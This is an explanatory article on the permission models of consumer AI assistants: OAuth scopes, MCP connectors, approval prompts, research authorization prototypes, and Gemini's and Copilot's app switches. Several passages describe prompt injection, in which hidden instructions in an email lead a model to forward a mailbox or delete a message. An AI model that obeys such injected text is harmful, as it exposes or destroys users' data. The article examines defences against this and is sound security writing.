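# Permission models of consumer AI assistants: how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Siri, Alexa+ and others limit access to apps and devices

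## How an assistant gets access to accounts and devices

An AI assistant's permission model is the set of rules and checks that determine which of a person's accounts, files and devices the assistant can reach, and what it can do there. Consumer assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa+ now read email, edit files, change calendars, control devices and spend money, often through the user's accounts with other companies. Their makers limit this access at different points, and a single request may pass through half a dozen checks run by different companies.

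Many of the mechanisms that give assistants access are older than the assistants. For online services, the main one is OAuth, a standard that lets one company's software act on a user's account at another company without learning the password. Most later work builds on the version set out in *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012). *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. The user signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a credential of its own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body, describes this consent flow as the primary way for consumers to give an assistant authority over email, social media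 or financial data.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types to Claude, Anthropic's assistant: "Reply to the dentist's email, move the appointment, and share last year's invoice." Google holds the data. The email is in Gmail, the appointment is in Google Calendar and the invoice is a PDF in Google Drive.

**The connection screen.** The user first has to connect the accounts. In Claude, the user chooses from a directory of connectors, which link the assistant to outside services. Anthropic controls this screen, and the language model has no part in it. If the user never connects Drive, the model can't reach the invoice through a connector, even by mistake.

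**The consent page.** Choosing a Google connector opens a page run by Google, where the user signs in and sees the scopes that the assistant's maker is requesting. A scope is a named set of permissions, such as reading mail. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, the user approves each scope individually. For Gmail, the page mentions sending email. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* tells users to expect this and says that Claude can send email, but by default does so only with the user's explicit approval. Anthropic, not Google, is responsible for that restriction. The approved scopes limit what the model can do through the connector, including by mistake.

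After the user consents, Google returns a code, which the assistant's software exchanges for an access token and a refresh token. The software attaches the access token to its requests and, as Google explains, uses the refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. Without a refresh token, users of Google's own servers for AI tools have to sign in again about every hour. The access token records what the user granted but nothing about the dentist, so the software could use it to read any other message in the mailbox. A model's mistake cannot expand the token's permissions, since only Google issues tokens. The user can revoke consent at Google at any time.

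**The assistant's own settings.** In Claude, a user can switch off a connector or disable particular tools, and the owner of a business account can block an action for everyone on the account. Anthropic says these settings can only narrow what the outside service allows. If the model picks a disabled tool, Anthropic's software should refuse to run it. The user relies on Anthropic to enforce this, because the token Google receives is valid whether or not the user has switched off sending in Claude.

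Many assistants reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools with descriptions, and the assistant's software, called the client, passes the list to the model. The model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result. Google, for example, runs MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. On the Gmail server, `search_threads` finds an email, `get_thread` fetches its text, and `create_draft` saves a reply in the drafts folder for the user to send.

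MCP's specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the request, which can introduce errors. If the model writes a date in the wrong format, the server returns an error and the model can try again. But if it moves the wrong appointment, or shares the invoice from 2024 when the user meant 2025, the server doesn't detect the mistake because the call is well formed.

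Attackers can also cause errors deliberately through prompt injection. They hide instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Limits that apply regardless of the model's output are therefore very important.

Before a consequential action, the client can pause and show the user an **approval prompt** describing what it is about to do. Claude does this by default before it sends mail or shares a file. The assistant's maker enforces the pause, and the user can catch a wrong appointment or a strange recipient if the prompt shows it and they read it. MCP recommends such prompts and recommends showing the user the details of the call, but requires neither. Google's servers can also send their own confirmation form for sensitive calls. The company that holds the data then decides when to ask, although the assistant's software still has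 to display the form.

When a request arrives with its token, the server decides whether to carry it out. The Model Context Protocol has optional authorization rules, which require a server that uses them to validate the token on every request and confirm that it was meant for that server. The server refuses an expired token. If a token's scope is too narrow, the server should return an error that names the missing scopes, and the client can then ask the user for broader consent. For example, xAI starts the Gmail connector for its assistant Grok with read access alone, and requests the sending scope only when an organization's administrator has enabled sending. An attempt to send an email with the read-only token would fail, even if the user wanted it sent.

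Google also applies the user's own access rights, so the assistant cannot open a file that nobody shared with the user. This final check cannot catch a mistaken action that the granted permissions allow. For example, if the token covers file sharing and the user has approved the prompt, the assistant can still share the wrong invoice.

### Three meanings of "allowed"

Even in this small errand, what the service permits, what the assistant's settings permit, and what the user asked for are three different things. The table is for a user who has granted Claude's full set of Google scopes.

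| Action | Google permits it | Claude's settings permit it | The user asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the reply to the dentist | Yes | After approval | Yes |
| Send the reply when the user has disabled the sending tool | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share the wrong year's invoice | Yes | After approval | No |
| Forward the dentist's email to a stranger | Yes | After approval | No |
| Open a file that nobody shared with the user | No | Makes no difference | No |

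Software can enforce the two middle columns because they consist of scopes and switches. The last column consists of what the user wrote in the chat and what they intended. In the chain above, only the model and the user check an action against it.

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the IETF, makes a similar distinction between the authority a grant conveys in principle, such as booking parks, and proof that the user agreed to a specific action, such as booking Sunnyvale Park for $25 on a given date. OAuth handles the grant of authority but has no standard for that proof. In the draft's example, a woman asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon, she receives a request for permission to book parks and write to her calendar. The consent page lets her answer only yes or no, without telling her which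 park it would book or whether there is a fee.

The same gap limits how she can withdraw access. She can revoke a token, but OAuth has no standard way to cancel everything connected with the picnic without affecting the assistant's other work.

### Other routes to the same mailbox

The dentist's email is also within reach of assistants that skip large parts of this chain.

When Gemini works on Gmail, Google both makes the assistant and holds the mail. Chen and colleagues observe that a platform's built-in AI typically never passes through the authorization layer at all, because it runs inside the application. There is then no outside company to name on a consent page and no third-party token to revoke, and the user depends on whatever switches the platform provides. (Common ownership does not always mean this. Google's coding tool Antigravity has to go through OAuth to use the Workspace MCP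 servers, much as Claude does.)

An assistant can also get access by operating a browser or reading the screen. For example, it opens Gmail in a session where the user has already signed in, and clicks on the page. South's paper warns that such tools bypass all the traditional controls on access through programming interfaces. Scopes do not apply, so the assistant can in principle do whatever the user could do on that page, and the service may be unable to tell the assistant from the user. The remaining limits are the assistant maker's own settings and prompts, plus any extra confirmation that the website requires of every user.

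The route affects what an assistant can do, even in ordinary tasks. If the dentist had sent the invoice as an attachment, the Gmail connector would give Claude details about the file but not its contents, while an assistant in a browser could open it. One product may use two routes at once. When Claude edits a Google document in a pane beside the chat, the connector makes the changes, but the pane needs a separate Google session to display them. If the connector and the session belong to different accounts, Claude tells the user and offers to switch.

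Chen and colleagues note that OAuth, which governs access over a network, was not designed to manage what a program may do on a laptop or phone. The operating system controls that through its own prompts and by confining apps to their own areas. Their draft gives the example of a user who asks a desktop assistant to clear out the downloads folder. The task requires access to only that folder, but developers often install the assistant's local component with broad and lasting rights because there is no standard way to translate the request into such a narrow permission.

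### How common the main checks are

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogued 21 production systems as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Sixteen had scope configuration, which is broader than an OAuth scope and means someone sets limits on the tools, files or networks the system can access. Fifteen had runtime approval, a pause for the user's yes or no. Fourteen had policy specification, or written rules about what the system may do. None relied on what the paper calls intent anchoring, where software automatically compares each action with the user's original request.

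These numbers describe programmers' tools better than the assistant in the dentist example. Of the 17 products in the paper's comparison of scope settings, nine are coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and five are frameworks or platforms for developers building their own systems. The other three are ChatGPT, Manus and OpenClaw. The figure for written rules may also be a little high, because the 14 rows for production systems in the table behind it cover only 11 products. Claude Code has three rows and Cursor has two.

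Adoption shows that companies find these checks practical to ship, not that the checks work, so Wang and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they read the pattern as large-scale validation of keeping people in the loop. In the same paper, they call the present form of human participation "broken" because it leaves users to choose between constant interruption and weak protection.

### Where the limit should sit

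Designers can put the main weight on almost any link in the chain, and each choice has something to be said for it:

- **When the user connects the account.** A narrow grant holds even if the model errs or an attacker takes control of it.
- **App by app.** A single switch for email or calendar is something that most people can find and use.
- **In the operating system or device.** The limit then sits outside the assistant, and one set of controls can cover several assistants.
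- **Before each action.** Only the user knows what the user meant, and the details are known only at that moment.
- **In a reviewing model.** Software can look at every action without tiring, and can leave the user alone when nothing is wrong.
- **With the company that holds the data.** That company runs the final check in any case, and can impose the same terms on every assistant that connects.

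The disagreement between these positions depends largely on three factual questions. The first is whether access grows beyond what the user granted. If it usually does, a careful decision at the start protects the user less than it appears to. The second is whether users understand what they are granting, since a consent page or a switch is a poor safeguard for someone who misreads it. The third is whether approvals and rules stop unwanted actions. If people approve prompts without reading them and models break the rules, protection has to depend more on limits that neither the user nor the model can waive during a task.

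## Limiting access when the account is connected

OAuth scopes are the clearest example of a limit that neither the user nor the model can waive during a task. The data holder checks every request itself, regardless of why the assistant sent it. If a hidden instruction in an email persuades the model to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, Gmail will refuse the request if the assistant's token is read-only. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes"*, a programmer tries to send a message and gets error 403 with that phrase as the explanation, as a deceived model would.

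This check matters more because the software between the model and the account often lacks one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common frameworks for building AI agents, found that the frameworks restrict which tools a model can use but by default do not authorize each call. Consumer products may add their own checks, as Claude does.

So the case for scopes is strong wherever a scope exists that matches what the user wants. For email, there often isn't one.

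### What Gmail's scopes can express

Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail and tells developers to choose the narrowest that will do. Six of them cover most of what people ask an assistant to do with email:

| Scope | An instruction that needs it | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | "Who emailed me today?" | Seeing the headers and labels of all other mail, but no message text |
| `gmail.readonly` | "Summarize the dentist's email" | Reading every other message, and the mail settings |
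| `gmail.send` | "Tell Ana I'll be late" | Sending anything to anyone |
| `gmail.compose` | "Draft a note for me to check" | Sending it, or any other message |
| `gmail.modify` | "Move old newsletters to the trash" | Reading, writing and sending mail |
| `https://mail.google.com/` (full access) | "Permanently delete these messages" | Everything above |

No Gmail scope lets an app write drafts without also letting it send email. Google describes `gmail.compose` as "Manage drafts and send emails", and a similar scope for Gmail add-ons (small programs that run inside Gmail) also covers both. An assistant meant only to write drafts therefore also has permission to send them. Sending has to be blocked some other way, such as by leaving the sending tool off the assistant's tool list.

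A user also can't limit a scope to one sender, one thread or a range of dates. An assistant needs the same permission to read the dentist's latest email as to read everything the user has received since 2009. The add-on scopes come closest to an exception, since they apply only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it, but they don't help an assistant that runs in its own app.

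Scopes work well for allowing one kind of action but not another, such as reading mail but not sending it, or moving it to the trash but not permanently deleting it. A user who only wants summaries can have an assistant that cannot send mail through the connector, provided that its maker requests only `gmail.readonly`.

### Google's review, and the checkboxes

Google also controls which companies may request access. It sorts scopes into three tiers that require increasing levels of verification. Editing Gmail labels is "non-sensitive" and needs only basic verification of the app. Sending mail is "sensitive" and needs more. Reading, composing, modifying and full access are all "restricted", as are the broad Drive scopes on Google's *Restricted Scopes* list. A company that stores restricted data on its servers, or transmits it, must also pass through a security assessment, which Nylas, a company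 that sells email connections to developers, calls CASA. An assistant whose model reads mail in a data center would seem to fall under this rule.

Oddly, under these tiers a company whose assistant prepares drafts for the user to check faces a heavier review than one whose assistant just sends emails, because `gmail.compose` is restricted while `gmail.send` is only sensitive. This is probably because managing drafts involves reading them. The review checks the company and its app, so reviewers can catch careless storage or an unjustified request for access. But they can't tell whether a particular task needs the whole mailbox, because the review takes place long before the user asks for anything.

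Users can narrow a request through granular consent, Google's name for approving or refusing each scope separately. During 2025, Google brought the feature to the editor for Apps Script, its system for writing small programs on top of Docs, Sheets and Gmail, and to unpublished apps and add-ons written there. Google (2025) announced on November 24 that published ones would follow. In its example, a script asks for access to a user's spreadsheets and forms, and the user allows only the spreadsheets. The change applies to new grants, including renewals after a grant expires, but leaves existing grants as they were.

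Granular consent doesn't let users split permissions that Google groups into a single scope. If an assistant requests `gmail.modify`, for example, one checkbox covers both reading and sending email. An app can refuse to run if the user grants only some of the permissions it requests, and Google suggests this as a safeguard for scripts that are missing a scope. Granular consent also depends on users reading the checkboxes.

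### Why finer scopes would not be enough

The main objection to scopes applies beyond Google's list. As in the picnic example, a scope grants a general power when the user wants a specific action. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general power an operator, such as "transfer", and the specific action an operation, which is the operator plus its details. When a user tells an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can ask only about transfers in general, and never learns the amount, the recipient, or that the user wanted only one transfer.

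Sharma and colleagues argue that adding more scopes, such as one for transfers up to $500, fails for several reasons. Each detail multiplies the number of scopes, amounts vary continuously, and some details don't exist yet when the user consents. No scope defined in advance can express "a quarter of my Citi balance". Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about smart homes, where separate permissions for hundreds of devices could produce a consent page with thousands of entries. They add that there is no standard way to attach a condition to a scope, such as "only at 7 a.m. on weekdays" or "no more than 100 papers an hour".

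*Beyond OAuth* proposes that the task itself should be the permission. Its system, PAuth, works like this for a user who wants to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the assistant cannot alter it, and the text goes to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the calls that bank should receive. Chase's part, which the paper calls a slice, permits a transfer to the user's Citi account, for the balance divided by four, if the balance exceeds $1,000.
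3. The assistant asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records the number and where it came from.
4. The assistant asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, does the division and lets the payment through. If the assistant asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, and on 634 deliberately wrong calls. It stopped all 634 calls. With the tasks' original wording, 71 went through without a prompt and 29 led to one. All 100 went through without a prompt after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. For example, they added a sentence giving the new amount to "Please check and update my rent payment for the next month".

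For consumer assistants, the 71 is probably more informative, because the original wording is closer to how people talk. The paper treats ambiguity as a separate problem. That is right for its criticism of OAuth, since even "transfer exactly $100 to Bob" yields too broad a grant. But ambiguity does matter for the remedy, which needs something precise to check against. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that slicing a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request a broader slice than the user intended. Free text is also difficult, because PAuth treats anything a language model generates during a task as unpredictable, and no value can match it. A reply to the dentist that the assistant writes itself would seem to need the user's approval every time.

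To adopt PAuth, a service would have to run or rent a language model, check every call against the slice, sign its results, and exchange keys with other services. The translation costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model. Services would also see the full text of the user's request, including the parts that concern other companies. For less sensitive sites, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted go-between that holds the OAuth tokens and does the checking, though the protection would then depend on how reliable the go-between is.

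### Putting the details in the request

A less ambitious fix is already an IETF standard. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field to the OAuth request in which an app can specify exactly what permission it is requesting. The main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", with the account number. Another is a request to read one folder and write to a single item inside it.

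The app sends this description when it asks for consent. The data holder's authorization server rejects anything it doesn't recognize, shows the user the details, and issues a token tied to those details. That server and the one that holds the data then enforce the limit together. The check still happens at the service, which is the main strength of scopes, and the limit can be as specific as "$100 to Bob".

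The standard is a specification, so it comes with no test results. Each service has to define its own types of request, explain them to users and enforce them. Gmail, for example, could define a type for "read this thread", but Google would have to build it. There is no general rule for deciding whether one request covers more access than another, because each service gives the fields its own meaning. Apps also rely on arrangements made in advance, because they have no standard way to discover what a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a standard way to do this.

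Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be known when the user consents. An assistant that has to search the mailbox to find the right thread needs broad access before it can ask for narrow access, and a six-step task may require six consent pages.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, try to get around this by putting a rule in the request instead of fixed values. In one of their examples, an assistant can add items to a shopping cart if the amount is at most 50. The service checks the rule at each call, and the ordinary scope still sets the outer limit. This would work well for budgets, and users wouldn't have to return to the consent page as long as the assistant stayed within the rule. However, every participating service would need to run software that interprets such rules. A spending limit is also looser than an instruction.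 Sharma and colleagues point out that an assistant told to pay $100 isn't allowed to pay $499 just because its limit is $500.

### Choosing the smallest set of existing scopes

If services won't create finer permissions, an assistant can still request as few of the existing ones as possible, and only when a task needs them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this automatically. It sits between the assistant and the user's accounts and starts with no permissions.

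MiniScope reads each service's public documentation to learn which scopes permit which methods, the individual commands that the service accepts. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing scope A below scope B if B permits everything A does. When the user sets a task, the assistant submits a plan listing its intended calls. MiniScope then has to find the least permissive set of scopes that covers the plan. The choice is not trivial, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

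MiniScope chooses which scopes to request by solving an integer program. Each scope *s* has a variable *x*ₛ, which is 1 if MiniScope requests the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and a weight *c*ₛ, which is the number of methods the scope gives access to. The solver minimizes the sum of *c*ₛ*x*ₛ while ensuring that at least one requested scope covers each planned call. The user sees the resulting request and can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse it.

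In one example, a user asks for a reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Because the new plan includes deleting the email, MiniScope prompts the user for full access to Gmail, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It made tasks take 1–6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. No real users took part. The researchers also ran the solver on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in late 2025, and found six that requested more access than their advertised tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that gave access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and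 its Notion connector requested access to 32 methods when 13 would have been enough.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the solver at the same job, finding the smallest set 70–83% of the time. That gap may have narrowed since. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026), an October study, tested six newer models, which picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. However, they were choosing from a prepared list, which is easier than working out the answer. The better argument for a solver now is probably that it is predictable and takes little compute.

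Xu points out that a task doesn't always have a single smallest scope. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an assistant could use a scope that opens 286 methods, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that opens 565, and neither scope contains the other. Counting methods, as MiniScope does, favors the first, but many users would surely prefer the read-only scope. Among tasks that Xu generated from the companies' own permission tables, 3.2% of those for Google and about 30% of those for Microsoft had no single smallest scope. How often this happens in real use is unknown.

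Counting the methods a scope opens also doesn't measure how much data each method reaches. Google Calendar has a scope for reading only public events, a kind of limit that Gmail lacks. MiniScope's hierarchy ranks this scope as broader than the general scope for reading events because it opens more methods.

MiniScope works without any changes to the service, though the service could help by publishing an official table of methods and scopes. The drawback is that MiniScope itself keeps the user's real credentials and narrows the access, so part of the protection moves from the data holder to a go-between. MiniScope also can't set limits finer than the service's scopes. For example, if the user has allowed sending, it won't stop a message to the wrong person.

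### Dividing up the data

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), which shares its first author with *Beyond OAuth*, organizes permissions around an application's data instead of its commands. Each application describes its data as a tree. A calendar might divide into years, months and days, and a wallet into cards and transactions. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026.

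When the assistant makes a call, a function supplied by the application uses the call's details to determine which parts of the tree it needs. AC4A subtracts the parts the user has granted and blocks the call if any remain. For example, if the user has granted access to January and the assistant asks for events from January 1 to February 15, AC4A blocks the call because the user hasn't granted access to February 1 to 15.

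The same permissions apply when the assistant uses a browser, where OAuth scopes don't help. AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page with solid boxes before the assistant sees the page. This requires someone to write a file that matches parts of the page to parts of the tree.

Sharma and Grossman report two demonstrations, a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, but no error rates. In the booking, the user had granted read access for June 2026. AC4A refused to show July or add an event on June 29, and it refused to book Delta flight 1847 until the user allowed that booking. This shows that the mechanism works on requests the researchers chose, but not how often AC4A would block something legitimate or whether people could manage the permissions.

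To support AC4A, a service would have to supply the tree, a list of actions, a function that maps calls to permissions, and another that does the subtraction. Outsiders can do this work for web pages, and the researchers wrote a file for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement. But a redesign can break such a file, and anything on the page that the file doesn't mention stays visible. Sharma and Grossman call maintaining these mappings their most significant practical limitation.

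Of the proposals here, AC4A comes closest to providing the limits that Gmail's scopes lack. Its design would allow an email service to define a tree by sender or by thread, so a user could let an assistant read only the dentist's emails. AC4A can't yet express conditions such as "check out if the total is under $200", and a permission lasts until the user removes it. An assistant allowed to move one of Tuesday's appointments could later delete another.

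### Whether anyone has adopted them

As far as public documentation shows, no consumer assistant has adopted Rich Authorization Requests for its connectors, or adopted in any form MiniScope, AC4A or PAuth, which are research prototypes. PAuth has been tested on OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, but the researchers added it themselves and used simulated services.

The prototypes are also hard to compare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. *Beyond OAuth* counts wrongly refused actions, *MiniScope* simulates the burden on users, and *AC4A* measures neither.

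The larger obstacle is probably that every proposal except MiniScope requires work by the companies that hold the data, while much of the benefit goes to users of other companies' assistants. Standards could reduce that work, but the IETF drafts about AI agents are still proposals by individuals. One of them, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), expired in February 2026 without becoming a standard. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, recommends applying and extending existing standards instead of defining new protocols. Platforms have instead begun to request the old scopes later, as xAI does with Gmail's sending scope.

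## Switching access on app by app: Gemini and Copilot

Gemini and the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot give the user a few switches, each for a whole app or a group of apps, rather than dividing access more finely. Google and Microsoft already hold much of the data these switches control, because many of their users keep mail, calendars and files with them.

One good argument for broad switches is that people often can't tell in advance which app holds the answer. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes standing in line at a tire shop without knowing his minivan's tire size. Gemini suggested several tires based partly on family road trips it found in Google Photos, an app few people would think to include when choosing permissions for a question about tires. It also read the license plate number from a picture and identified the van's trim level by searching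 Gmail.

Woodward, a Google vice president, also argues that because the data "already lives at Google", users don't have to send it to another company. He adds that the connection is off by default, can be turned on with a single tap, and lets users choose which apps to include. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) gives a simpler reason for connections, which is that they make it easier for people to find their content across several accounts.

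### Gemini's six switches

Gemini has two levels of access to a user's apps. The basic level, Connected Apps, lets Gemini look things up and do simple tasks such as adding a calendar event. At this level, Google tells users to mention email, documents or their calendar in each new conversation. The higher level, Personal Intelligence, lets Gemini combine data from several apps, draw conclusions about the user, and use them whenever they might improve an answer.

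Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* groups the apps for Personal Intelligence as follows, as of November 2026:

| Switch | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Tasks, Chat and Meet |
| Search services | Search, Maps (except Timeline), Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News |
| Contacts | Google Contacts and contacts from the user's signed-in device |
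| Google Wallet | Wallet and payment services |
| Google Photos | The photo library, where Google offers this |
| YouTube | Data such as viewing history |

Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. By July, it was rolling the feature out globally, except in the European Economic Area. The feature is for personal accounts and stays off until the user turns it on. It is then on by default in every new chat, but the user can switch it off for individual chats.

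Defaults are less strict at the basic level, where Google says some Connected Apps work with Gemini automatically until the user disconnects them. If a user types @ and picks an app that isn't connected, Gemini either connects it or asks for permission.

The switches also depend on other settings. To connect Workspace, a user must have Keep Activity on, which saves Gemini chats, and turn on "Smart features in other Google products" in Gmail's settings. To connect Photos, a user must turn on face grouping, identify their own face, and let Google estimate missing locations, according to Google's instructions from March.

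### What Google does with connected data

Gemini can use connected apps to make inferences about a person as well as to look things up. Google says it uses Photos to infer a person's interests, relationships and where they have been, partly by matching their face with locations and times. It warns that the shared data may include information related to race, religion or health. Wallet can also share payment methods and details of linked bank accounts. Woodward says that Gemini is meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. He also admits that it can make mistakes, for example by wrongly inferring that a father who photographs his son's golf games loves golf.

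Google tells users that Gemini will also have access to new data added to a connected app, so a user who connects Workspace today also gives Gemini access to emails that arrive next year.

Woodward wrote in January that Google doesn't train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library, but on "limited info" such as prompts and responses. The help page repeats the claim about the inbox, but adds that Google trains on summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from emails and files while answering. If an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the email itself. Google says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in this material before training on it. Even so, in June it advised users not to connect apps containing personal information they wouldn't want used for training, which would rule out Gmail for most people.

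Human reviewers see some of the same material. Google says it disconnects this material from the user's account before outside reviewers receive it, and reduces the personal details. Feedback is an exception, because under the June rules, sending it can let reviewers see parts of the user's actual inbox or photo library, even though Woodward asks users to give a "thumbs down" when Gemini personalizes an answer badly.

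Until now, users have not been able to connect Workspace and opt out of training, because the connection requires Keep Activity, which permits training. McNeal (2026) reported on November 17, in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, that an update due in the following weeks will let users keep their chat history while opting out of training. But Google will keep the chats of users who turn history off for about two months, up from the 72-hour limit in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October.

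### After the switch is off

Turning off an app's switch stops Gemini from fetching more data from that app, but doesn't erase what Gemini has already used. Excerpts and answers stay in the user's Gemini activity for 18 months by default, and Google can keep using them for training. To stop Gemini from using information from an email, the user has to disconnect Workspace and delete every chat that contains it. Deleting the email itself may have no effect on Gemini for days.

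Neither step affects chats that human reviewers have already seen, which Google keeps for up to three years. If a user turns Keep Activity off and later turns it back on, Gemini regains access to the apps that were connected before.

### Which actions Gemini asks about

The Workspace switch now covers actions as well as lookups. In 2026 Google added Gemini Spark, since renamed Tasks, an agent that carries out longer tasks, sometimes on a schedule while the user is offline. It can reply to and forward emails, cancel meetings, and rename or delete files in Drive. In August it required Google's most expensive plan, AI Ultra, but Bonggolto (2026), in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*, reported on November 18 that Google had dropped the charge. Users can turn Tasks off separately, but Workspace doesn't have separate switches for reading and acting.

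Google relies on approval prompts for the difference. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* lists the actions for which Gemini is "designed to ask" for confirmation:

- sending messages
- modifying the user's data
- making purchases
- submitting web forms

Gemini also asks before each task that involves browsing the web, and may have the user take over the browser to enter a password or payment details. On Pixel phones that let Gemini make calls, the user must first approve the information it will share.

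The scope of "modifying your data" is unclear. Taken literally, the phrase would include archiving a newsletter, one of Google's suggested uses. But Google separately says users must review edits to shared documents, which suggests that some edits to private ones go through without a prompt. Users can also give or refuse permission in advance. The October privacy notice lists four choices: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". The notice also warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise it closely.

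### Copilot's connectors

Consumer Copilot can connect to OneDrive, Outlook.com, Google Drive, Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts. Each connection is opt-in: the user picks a service, signs in and authorizes Copilot. On the web and on phones, the user can turn connectors on or off for individual conversations. If someone asks "What's on my Outlook calendar tomorrow?" before connecting Outlook, Copilot prompts them for permission to connect.

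Microsoft describes connectors as a way to "find, summarize, and act on information", but as of May 2026 every example on its help page was a lookup, such as finding a flight confirmation or a friend's email address. The page described no approval prompt for individual actions. Such a prompt would be of little use if connectors only read information, but Microsoft doesn't rule out other uses.

Microsoft limits its use of the data more strictly than Google does. Microsoft says it doesn't train Copilot on data from connected services, keep a separate copy, or use the data for personalization without permission. But answers that quote an email stay in the conversation history until the user deletes the conversation. This suggests that a broad switch doesn't have to come with broad rights to reuse the data. Google could keep its single Workspace switch and still leave excerpts out of training,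 as it seems to concede in its November announcement.

### A calendar without the email

Suppose a user wants help with appointments but doesn't want an assistant anywhere near their email. The outcome depends less on the assistant than on whether its maker also runs the calendar:

| Assistant and calendar | Can the user connect the calendar alone? |
|---|---|
| Gemini with Google Calendar | No, the Workspace switch also connects Gmail |
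| Copilot with Google Calendar | Yes, in the Windows app |
| Copilot with Outlook calendar | No, the Outlook connector also covers email and contacts |

In Gemini, connecting the calendar also connects nine other services, including the mailbox. Typing @ and choosing Calendar directs that one request to the calendar but leaves the mailbox connected. Turning off Personal Intelligence for the chat doesn't separate them either. To share the calendar without the mailbox, the user has to leave Workspace off and upload a screenshot of the week, which Gemini can read but not change. If Keep Activity is on, Google may use the screenshot to improve its services, with the help of human reviewers.

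According to Microsoft, the settings page in Copilot's Windows app lists Gmail and Google Calendar separately, so a user can enable only the calendar. Whether this is possible on the web and on phones is less clear, because Microsoft's help page lists Google's mail, calendar and contacts together. If Microsoft also requests access to mail, Google's consent page should show that. But a user whose appointments are in Outlook has to accept a connector that also covers the mailbox.

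Google Calendar is easier to separate from Gmail in Microsoft's Copilot than in Google's own Gemini. Google already has separate scopes for mail and calendars, so the single Workspace switch is a product choice rather than a technical limit. There is a reasonable case for that choice. One of Google's sample requests is to check an email about a trip to Tahoe and add the trip to the calendar, which would fail if the user had connected only one of the two apps. But Google could keep the single switch as the default and still let users exclude Gmail.

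### When nobody outside checks

More detailed settings would not answer the other objection, that no outside company enforces the limits when Gemini reads Gmail or Copilot reads Outlook. When Claude reads Gmail, Google enforces them. Google and Microsoft may well have good internal controls, but users have to take their word for it.

Google argues that the user already trusts it with the data, so connecting Gemini doesn't expose the data to anyone new. Gemini also tries to cite its sources so that the user can check them. Microsoft similarly says that Copilot works only with content the user's account can already view.

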